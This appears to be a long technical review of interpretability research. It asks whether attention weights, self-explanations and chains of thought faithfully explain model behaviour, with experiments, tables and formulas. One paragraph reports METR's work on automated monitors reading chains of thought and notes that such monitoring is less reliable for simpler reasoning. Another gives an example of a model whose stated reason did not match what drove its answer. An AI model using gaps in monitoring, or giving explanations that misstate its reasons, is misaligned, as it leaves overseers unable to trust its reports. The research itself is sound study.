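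Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that networks learn two algorithms. They grouped neurons that responded at the same frequency and analysed each group as a whole. They did this for a supposed Clock network and a supposed Pizza network, both from Zhong and colleagues' repository. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

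If every network runs the same algorithm, the algorithm's entropy is zero, and no attention pattern can be informative about which one is running. But Zhong and colleagues found a difference between the two networks when they measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two numbers, on a scale where 1 means identically. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33. Attention may therefore still be informative about how the output responds to each number, whether or not that difference counts as a difference of algorithm. A claim that a pattern carries traces of the algorithm has to specify which algorithms the pattern distinguishes and how.

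### Two thought experiments

Multiplying a head's output by zero leaves its attention pattern unchanged, because the head computes the pattern from queries and keys alone. The value matrix does not appear in the formula for the pattern in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In the "a dull film" example, the weights at "film" would still be 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, but the head would add (0, 0) to the stream.

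Changing these weights cannot affect the model's output, so any causal explanation that gives them a role is false. But the weights still depend on the vectors that earlier layers produced. If "dull" has a large weight because an earlier layer marked it as an adjective, someone who knows how this head works can infer that marking from the weights. The other layers may well use the information that these weights reveal.

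It matters when the multiplication by zero begins. If it begins after training, the query and key matrices have already learned to pick out something that was useful to the model. If it begins before training, changing those matrices never changes the error, so training can't improve them and they stay close to their random starting values. The attention pattern still depends on the model's internal state, but in an arbitrary way that would be harder to interpret.

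Zhong and colleagues found something similar in a trained network's token vectors, rather than in its attention. Their constant-attention network had six circles. It was 99.7% accurate with only three of them and 16.7% accurate with only the other three. They conjecture that the weaker circles formed early in training to make up for errors in the stronger ones, and that the network later relied on them much less. If so, the weaker circles are traces of how the network developed and a poor guide to how it now adds.

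The opposite case is a head that averages all positions equally. With n positions, every weight is 1/n, so the weights reveal nothing about the text except its length. Removing the head may still ruin the model. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network could not add its two numbers without averaging, because no position would have access to both. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention can also handle a more structured task, generating correctly nested brackets of any length.

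Such a pattern may still be informative about the algorithm. It shows that one of the network's steps is taking an average, and someone comparing many networks could use it to distinguish those that average from those that select. But once an observer knows that the head always averages, its heatmap for a new text adds no information.

### Attention patterns as program logs

A log is a record that a program prints while it runs. Logs help people work out what a program did, but deleting the instruction that prints them usually doesn't change the program's results. A log can therefore be informative without having a causal role in those results.

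The same log can be informative or useless depending on the inputs and on what the observer already knows. Suppose that the two sorting routines from the discussion of faithfulness, insertion sort and selection sort, are equally likely, that each receives four different numbers in random order, and that the log prints the list after the first step. If the smallest number starts in third or fourth place, selection sort moves it to the front and insertion sort does not, so the line identifies the routine. If it starts in first or second place, both routines produce the same list. An observer who knows the starting order can therefore identify the routine half the time and otherwise learns nothing, so the line carries 0.5 bits on average. An observer who sees only the printed line gets about 0.31 bits. If the lists are already sorted, neither observer learns anything from the line.

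A program's log differs from an attention pattern in two ways. First, programmers write log messages for readers, and a message can be false, such as "list sorted" printed before the sorting has finished. Attention weights have no intended meaning, so any mistake lies in what a reader infers from them. Second, most attention weights take part in the computation, unlike log messages. They are more like the variables a debugger displays, some of which affect the result while others are left over from code that no longer does anything. Only the head whose output is multiplied by zero is strictly a log, because its pattern cannot affect the model's output. For any other head, researchers have to intervene to find out how much the output depends on the pattern.

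### Faithfulness defined as prediction

Some researchers use "faithful" to mean what "informative" means here. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They study self-explanations, in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer.

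Their test begins with a question, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease. A model answers and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess how the first will answer about another patient who differs in at most two characteristics. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

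$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped for every model. But explanations could also mislead, as when GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. It did not swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, yet it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

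This score measures usable information about the output, in accuracy instead of bits, for observers with the abilities of those five predictors. It is useful because it doesn't require access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial models, and because predicting behaviour is much of what people want explanations for. The researchers also intervene by changing the question and running the model again. But they intervene only on the input, so the score cannot distinguish between explanations that imply the same answers.

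For example, someone who mistakes insertion sort for selection sort will still predict every output correctly, so the false explanation is perfectly faithful by the predictive standard.

A comparison by Mayne and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to what happened inside the first, but its explanations still scored between 28% and 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the self-explanations. Self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, which Mayne and colleagues interpret as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the predictive value. Some of those explanations may have identified the true causes, but we cannot tell which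 from the score.

A low score does not prove that an explanation is false. A true explanation may be too complicated for the predictor to use, or it may tell the predictor something it had already guessed. The model's answers may also vary at random. A perfect predictor of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would have scored only 78%. Unlike an explanation's truth under a causal definition, its faithfulness under a predictive definition can change with the predictor's ability.

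For attention, merging the definitions would obscure the distinction that both thought experiments draw. A pattern whose head contributes nothing would count as faithful if it helped someone predict the output, while the pattern of an indispensable averaging head would count as unfaithful because it didn't help with prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, could also count as faithful because it helps users predict errors. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge causal faithfulness as a separate line of research, so the problem is mainly terminology. But someone who reads that an explanation is "faithful" may reasonably use it to decide what to change in the model.

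### Written reasoning and described activations

The same distinction arises for the chain of thought, the text a language model writes to work through a problem before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of the answers must be wrong, and the consistent preference for "yes" suggests that something other than the stated arguments produced the answers.

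METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. Its researchers gave models clues to problems the models could not otherwise solve. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. Here the target is whether the model used the clue, and the observer is the monitor. The text could misrepresent the model's reasons and still reveal that it used the clue. The finding applies only to clues complex enough to require written reasoning, and METR found monitoring less reliable for simpler reasoning.

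*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes a related argument about descriptions of a model's activations. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of a language model describes an activation in English, and another copy uses the description to approximate the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to closer approximations. Autoencoders trained on several Claude models recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

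The paper objects that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Its example is a description that makes two claims about a state, first that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second claim could be deleted, or replaced with a false one, with little effect on the score. With a false second claim, the description would still be highly informative about which state the model is in, at least to the copy that rebuilds the activation, but wrong about what the state does.

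Edited descriptions seem to be a counterexample. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its state mentioned an intention to rhyme on "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. According to the paper, the words matter, but the causal evidence comes from the steering. The edited word picked out a different state, and researchers learned what that state did only by changing the model's activations.

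## The argument from alternative attention weights

Jain and Wallace carried out the best-known interventions on attention weights. They replaced the weights that trained classifiers had computed with very different ones, and the predictions often barely changed. They concluded that attention heatmaps largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted some of the experiments but disputed their implications.

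The argument relies on two requirements for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, is that if attention weights show which words produced an output, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance do. The second, exclusivity, is that very different weights should produce a different output, because otherwise they would explain the original output equally well. Jain and Wallace found that attention in recurrent classifiers does not reliably meet either requirement. Even if their measurements are right, the conclusion that attention weights are not faithful explanations follows only if faithful explanations must meet these requirements.

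### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace tested models on seven datasets for binary text classification, several question-answering tasks, and one dataset (SNLI) where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Average text length ranged from 8 words in the simplest question-answering task to nearly 2,200 in one set of hospital discharge summaries. For each text, they used Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out importance. They repeated this with an averaging classifier, which has no recurrence.

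The table shows some of the average correlations. Ranges cover the different classes in a dataset.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent | Gradients, averaging | Leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
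| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that two measures put about 69% of pairs of words in the same order. A τ of 0.1 means 55%, hardly better than chance, and 0.65 means about 83%.

Long texts contain many unimportant words, whose ranking is mostly noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but pointed out that noise should affect every comparison. Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except for leave-one-out on SNLI. Attention may still agree well with the other measures about the few most important words, as Jain and Wallace also conceded.

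The low correlations have a more specific cause than a general failure of attention. With the weights held fixed, as they were in the gradient experiment, the output ŷ depends on a hidden state only through the weighted sum, so

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_t}=\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_\alpha}$$

The last factor is the same for every position, so the length of the gradient at each hidden state is proportional to its attention weight, and both rank the positions identically. Any disagreement must therefore come from the step between the words and the hidden states. In the averaging classifier, this step only multiplies each word's score by a factor specific to that word, and the correlations stay fairly high. In the recurrent classifier, every hidden state can depend on every word. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause. Their result is evidence against printing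 the weights over words, but not against using them to describe how the hidden states combine.

It is hard to defend a general requirement that attention weights agree with other importance measures. Jain and Wallace themselves said that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of their work convincing and did not dispute it, but later researchers did. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a 2021 study in which Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of importance measures. They argued that checking one measure against another assumes one of them is already nearly ideal.

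A narrower version of the requirement still holds despite this objection. If someone reads a heatmap as a prediction of how deleting words would affect the model's output, leave-one-out scores test that reading directly, and a correlation of 0.30 on film reviews means the prediction is poor. Interpreting the heatmap in another way would require a different test.

### Shuffled weights and the search for distant ones

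To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions 100 times, left the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, the median change was small even though one position had originally held a large weight. For the review containing "what a waste of time", it was 0.006.

They then searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that would leave the output nearly the same. For one alternative set of weights α̃, the problem is

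$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here α̂ is the original set of weights. Jain and Wallace set the tolerance ε at 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, because small differences add up over the larger number of possible answers. They searched for several alternatives at once, using an objective that also favored differences among them. In practice, they used gradient-based optimization with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε, then kept the set of weights furthest from α̂ that stayed within the tolerance.

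For many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of about 0.69, and the alternative weights fell on almost entirely different words. In the negative review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Texts with one dominant weight were only slightly harder to manipulate than the rest.

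On the Diabetes dataset, the classifier had to decide from a discharge summary whether doctors had recorded a diagnosis of diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling its attention changed the prediction a great deal, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace called this an exception to the rule. They suggested that a few words indicate diabetes with high precision, so the predicted probability falls when those words get little attention. When the classifier predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave nearly the same prediction as the originals. This difference supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case for measuring faithfulness by degrees, because attention mattered much more for one of the same classifier's two answers than for the other.

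A successful search for alternative attention weights shows that at least one set far from the original gives the same output, but that set could be a rare exception found by an optimizer. Shuffling the weights shows what a typical rearrangement does, so it provides better evidence that the output depends only weakly on how attention is distributed over the input.

The tolerance also means that alternative weights can change the logit much more when the prediction is confident, because probabilities change very little near 0 and 1. The negative review's score of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6. Any score up to 0.02 is within the tolerance, so any logit below about −3.9 passes, including one of −20. For a review with a score of 0.50, the logit could move only about 0.04 in either direction. The larger changes matter to someone who wants to know how much each hidden state contributed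 to the logit, but not to someone who only wants to know why the review received a negative label.

### Computed weights, several explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention weights are computed by a layer that is trained together with the rest of the model, so they are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from this layer and searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained model would put its attention on "was". They had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

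This objection succeeds against the claim that the alternatives are equally plausible explanations, because the heatmap that highlights "was" does not describe anything the classifier did. The objection is weaker against the experiment as a test of whether predictions depend on the weights. Every intervention overrides whatever normally sets a quantity, as when an engineer disconnects a thermostat and turns on the heating by hand. If shuffled weights leave a prediction unchanged, this is a fact about the trained final layer and the hidden states it receives, even if the attention layer would never have produced those weights.

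Wiegreffe and Pinter next replied that attention provides an explanation but not the only one, and that the existence of another does not make it false. A review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words on average, so about 179 weights combine to produce one number, and we should expect many combinations to give the same result. Some of Jain and Wallace's examples fit this reply well. In one question-answering task, a model read that John and Sandra had both travelled to the garden, and was asked where Sandra was. As Chaszczewicz describes it, the original attention was on Sandra's "garden", and the search moved it to John's. The answer stayed the same, as it should have, because both positions hold the right word.

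Whether the reply works depends on what the explanation claims. Someone who takes the motorway to work and arrives at nine might have arrived at the same time by the coast road. In that case, it is true that she took the motorway but false that she arrived at nine because she took it instead of the coast road. Attention weights record how the classifier combined its hidden states on this occasion, and the existence of alternative weights doesn't change that. The claim that "waste" was responsible for the score is more like the false claim about the motorway, because it implies that the score would have been different if the attention had been elsewhere.

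Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted this. They argued that exclusivity is irrelevant if an explanation only has to be plausible, but called it a well-defined requirement if the aim is to understand how the model as a whole gets from inputs to outputs. They also advised researchers not to treat attention as the one faithful account of how it does so. They therefore defended attention against the general charge that it is useless, but gave up the claim that most people make when they show a heatmap.

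Researchers still rely on this reply. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to defend attention over the sentences of a legal case, in a model that predicts which laws apply. The study then removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks how the predictions change. This test is a sensible addition because it can provide evidence that the predictions depend on those sentences, which the reply cannot.

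### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They retrained the classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts labelled positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the model finds). F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews, as a borderline case. The largest drop was on Diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

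The uniform baseline is a good control, and the two discarded datasets are poor evidence about attention in tasks that require it. But they are still good evidence that attention heatmaps can mislead, so discarding them helps attention's defenders less than it seems. A classifier trained without selective attention can learn to manage without it, but that doesn't tell us whether a classifier trained with attention depends on it. If it doesn't, its heatmap still looks like an explanation and will mislead users in the way Jain and Wallace warned about.

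Some tasks, such as translation, do require learned attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that uniform weights make translation substantially worse, while random weights barely affect text classification. The debate had concentrated on tasks in which attention matters least. The same article reports that even in translation, gradient-based methods recovered the correspondences between words better than attention did.

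Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter asked how much attention varies when nobody tries to change it. They trained the same classifier repeatedly with different random seeds, which set its starting values, and compared the resulting attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on the Diabetes dataset, the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely from seed to seed. This makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace found distant weights for these patients by deliberately searching for them.

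If ordinary retraining with a new seed can produce a very different heatmap for the same patient, then the explanation a user gets for the diagnosis depends on which copy of the model they received. But the hidden states also change with the seed, so the same position may hold different information in each model. Both heatmaps could then correctly describe how their own model combined its hidden states.

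### A model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection to the detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models that imitated the original classifier's outputs while attending to different words. For each text, this adversary a minimized the following loss relative to the base model b:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}[\alpha_a\|\alpha_b]$$

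The first term penalizes differences in output and the second rewards differences in attention. The number λ sets the trade-off between them. When λ is 0.0008, one more unit of attention divergence offsets 0.0008 more output distance. The adversary computes its attention weights for every text with the same parameters, so it is much more constrained than a search that starts afresh for each text.

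The table compares F1 scores for ordinary attention, uniform weights and two versions of the adversary. The numbers in brackets are the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model's attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's main results are the best F1 scores among adversaries with a divergence above 0.4, and the last column comes from their full results.

| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Uniform weights | Best adversary above 0.4 | Adversary at λ = 0.001 |
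|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.905 (0.615) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.815 (0.623) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.938 (0.576) |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.690 (0.646) |

These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDb, attention can move further than in the headline result, which had an F1 of 0.906 at a divergence of 0.405. Another adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with almost no loss in F1. The adversaries' outputs also stayed close to the base model's. Their average distance was already 0.011 at λ = 0, when the adversary had no incentive to change its attention, and rose only to 0.014 at the headline result and 0.022 at a divergence of 0.615.

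In other ways, the results support Wiegreffe and Pinter. At the same attention divergence, the separate search for each text had produced smaller output distances than any trained adversary did, so they said the search considerably exaggerated how easily attention can change. In one review, the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1. On the Diabetes dataset, moving the attention far from its original weights noticeably reduced accuracy, and positive cases were again the hardest to manipulate.

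*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticizes the design because the adversary has to reproduce the base model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. This pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. The attention of an equally accurate model that was free to make its own mistakes might differ more. The paper also points out that researchers cannot use a high divergence to tell a genuine alternative explanation from an adversarial one unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

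The results may not extend beyond classification. When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and to inference between sentences, it failed to produce different attention distributions. The optimization may have failed. But these tasks may also allow less variation in attention, since Wiegreffe and Pinter had already noticed that shuffling disturbed Jain and Wallace's question-answering model on CNN articles more than it disturbed their classifiers.

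A more basic problem with using the adversary to decide whether attention is faithful is that the adversary is a different model, with different hidden states, and may reach the same answers in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that Wiegreffe and Pinter's criticism relies mainly on the model assumption, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. This assumption is false even of the two sorting routines. Without it, the original heatmap and the adversary's could each be faithful to the model that produced it. Jain and Wallace's interventions are artificial, but they test more directly whether a prediction depended on attention, because they change the weights inside the model that made the prediction.

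### Exclusivity is irrelevant to informativeness

Attention weights can be informative even if other weights would give the same prediction, because what an observer can learn from them depends on which weights models produce in practice. The attention on "was" came from an optimizer outside the classifier, so it does not weaken any inference from the weights that the classifier computes.

Variation between trained models does bear on informativeness, because attention patterns are a poor clue to a model's algorithm if models running the same algorithm have unrelated patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter's full results are somewhat encouraging. When their adversaries were trained only to match the base model's outputs (λ = 0), the adversaries' attention was still close to the base model's, with divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. Ordinary weights were also useful to a simpler model, usually far more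 useful than the adversary's.

However, nobody in the exchange identified the algorithms that the classifiers ran, so the exchange could not show whether the weights contain information about those algorithms. Testing this requires models whose behaviour reveals which rule they have learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and found attention patterns that predicted a model's rule even when ablation showed that its output did not rely on them in the expected way.

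### What changed with Transformers

The objection is still raised, now about Transformers rather than recurrent classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for scoring input features, states that attention maps are not enough to explain a Transformer because the output does not uniquely identify the attention. Jain and Wallace's experiments established only that several attention patterns can lead to the same output, but Kadem and Zheng credit them with establishing the stronger claim that several patterns can implement the same computation.

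In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model carry information across a clause, and whether more attention to these tokens would improve its predictions. In four models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters, they added a constant δ to the score of each such token before the softmax, in every layer and head. At the largest setting, δ = 2, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, but this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones.

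They conclude that average attention is descriptive and that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, and an increase of about a fifth is small compared with the near-total replacements of attention weights in the 2019 experiments. Their test also measured average improvement, which can be zero even if many individual predictions change, and the mixed result for OPT suggests that some did. A token's hidden state can affect later positions in a Transformer only if some head attends to it, so the two kinds of contribution are hard to separate.

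Another of their experiments suggests that attention may still be informative. They measured how steeply average attention falls with distance, and how often a model could pick out the right name from several similar facts. At 80 tokens, attention was 92% below its five-token level in GPT-2, 90% below in the smaller LLaMA and 82% below in OPT. The models were right 10%, 58.5% and 84% of the time, respectively. Accuracy was therefore higher in the models whose attention fell less, although Dangal and Shakya present the difference between LLaMA and OPT as the opposite of what one would predict from attention. Results from three models that also differ in size and design cannot establish a general relationship, but they are not evidence against one.

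In other Transformers, changing only the attention does change the answers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studies models that generate intermediate visual states before they answer questions about a picture. The study took questions that the models answered correctly only with these states, removed the states, and then changed how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image, keeping the total attention on the image fixed. This recovered some of the lost answers, but even the study's "oracle" attention recovered only 49% to 60% of them, so the distribution of attention caused only part of the improvement.

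The 2019 argument did not distinguish whether the output depends on the attention weights from whether the highlighted token is responsible for the output. Attention sinks show that the first can be true without the second. Fesser and colleagues examined a sink in a model where the attention layer had to add nothing for some queries. These queries put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, compared with 1.2% for queries that required an actual contribution. When the researchers removed the sink and redistributed its attention, the output changed about six times as much for the first group as for the second. The weights were therefore far from interchangeable, yet the token with nearly all the weight contributed almost nothing. Someone reading a heatmap would be wrong to hold that token responsible, even though the weights met the exclusivity requirement.

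An unchanged output is also harder to interpret in a Transformer than in a classifier with one attention layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that when researchers ablate a head, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. A head may therefore have been important even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. The same paper warns that a single intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Causal evidence can therefore also fail to identify a unique explanation, and researchers need experiments for which the competing accounts predict different results.

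The agreement requirement looks different now that researchers can choose among heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied which parts of a text a language model had used to write its answer, defining use by the effect of removing each part. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to the three field goal distances, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

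They therefore learned a coefficient c for each head and scored each part i of the text by

$$s_i=\sum_{\ell,h} c_{\ell h}\,A_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

where A is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to that part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They fitted the coefficients by removing random parts of 2,000 training texts and observing how the probability of the answer changed. On new texts, the scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as a method that needs dozens of removals for every text, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the idea to pictures, with one attention feature for each head, or 1,152 in a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

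Attention weights can thus agree well with an interventional measure of importance, an agreement Jain and Wallace did not find in recurrent classifiers. But the weights alone were not enough, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had to learn which heads to trust. This took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs of the model, each with part of the text removed.

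## The argument from erasing attention weights

Replacing all of a classifier's attention weights can show that a prediction barely depends on them, but not whether the item with the largest weight matters more than the others. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested this by erasing chosen weights, rescaling the rest and checking whether the classifier's label changed.

The erasure test sets a lower standard than explaining a label in terms of input words. Attention passes if it ranks the hidden states by their effect on the label, whatever mix of words each state represents. Serrano and Smith called this the lowest standard of interpretability that anyone might expect attention to meet. Attention ranked the states better than chance, but often fell short of the standard.

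### Erasing one item

The classifiers assigned topics to questions from Yahoo Answers and ratings to reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, using five or ten labels. Some had a single attention layer over words, while others were hierarchical, with one attention layer combining the words of each sentence and another combining the sentences. Serrano and Smith erased weights only in the last attention layer, so each weight they erased in a hierarchical model applied to a whole sentence.

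In "Is Attention Interpretable?", Serrano and Smith (2019) compared erasing the largest attention weight with erasing a random one. Erasing the largest nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4.

Erasure affected the label even less. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, the label stayed the same after either erasure in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 8% to 12% of texts, erasing the top item changed the label but erasing the random item did not. The reverse happened in about 1% to 3%. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

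A short calculation explains how a large weight can have so little effect. Let ℓ be the final layer's score for the chosen label minus its score for a rival label, and let s_i be what this difference would be if item i had all the attention. The final layer is linear, so ℓ is the average of the s_i, weighted by attention. Erasing item i and rescaling the other weights changes ℓ by

$$\Delta\ell=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(\ell-s_i)$$

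The attention weight determines only the first factor. If s_i is close to ℓ, erasing the item changes very little unless it had almost all the attention. Two invented texts with identical heatmaps illustrate this:

| Weights | s for each item | ℓ before | ℓ after erasing the top item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.9 | 1.75 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, −1, 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The first text keeps its label because the other items also support it, while the second text's label changes to the rival. Serrano and Smith suspected that many of their texts were like the first. For example, a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

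### Erasing items until the label changes

Serrano and Smith next erased items in order of attention, largest first, until the label changed. A ranking that puts the items most important to the decision first should need few erasures. Trying every set of items would have taken too long, so they compared attention with three other rankings. One was random, one ordered items by the gradient of the top label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one ordered them by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

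Ranking by attention often took fewer erasures to change the label than a random order, but ranking by gradient did much better. Sixteen of the models had an encoder that mixed information between items before the last attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all sixteen, it beat the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. The gradient roughly measures how strongly each hidden state favours the chosen label, which is the part of the calculation attention weights leave out.

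Whichever ranking Serrano and Smith used, many texts kept their label until most of their items were erased. This may be because, as the calculation above shows, if every s_i is positive, the model cannot switch to the rival label while any item remains, since a weighted average of positive numbers is positive. Recurrent encoders probably bring models closer to this situation by spreading the evidence for a label across many hidden states. Labels changed after fewer erasures in models whose encoders mixed only neighbouring items, and after far fewer in models without encoders. In models without encoders, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.

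Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model" but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. In the hierarchical recurrent models, when exactly one of the two single erasures changed the label, it was the erasure of the item with the highest weight in roughly three quarters to nine tenths of cases. The weights are therefore informative, though noisy, about which of two sentences matters more to the model.

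Faithfulness requires more, because it concerns the role of a particular sentence in a particular decision. Erasing the top sentence changed the label in only about 9% to 14% of texts. A reader who took each heatmap to mean that the label depended on the highlighted sentence would usually have been wrong.

The experiments covered only text classifiers and used only one definition of importance. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that attention might instead pick out the items that most strongly support any label, including labels the model does not output. A change of label would also be too coarse a measure for translation or language modelling, where almost any disturbance can change the next word.

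### Methods built for input importance

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should use attention as an explanation. They observed that people who do so usually want to know which input words mattered most, and that the intended user is usually a model developer, who needs a true explanation more than a convincing one. They argued that such a user should choose a saliency method, which is designed to score input words by their relevance to a prediction.

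Some saliency methods use gradients. Multiplying the plain gradient by a word's vector estimates how much the word contributed. Gradients can be close to zero when a model is very confident, even for words that made it confident. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline x′, such as a row of blank tokens, to the actual input x:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

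Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the output score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the words. Occlusion scores words by erasing them, much like leave-one-out. These methods usually account for the whole computation from words to output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in it. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients.

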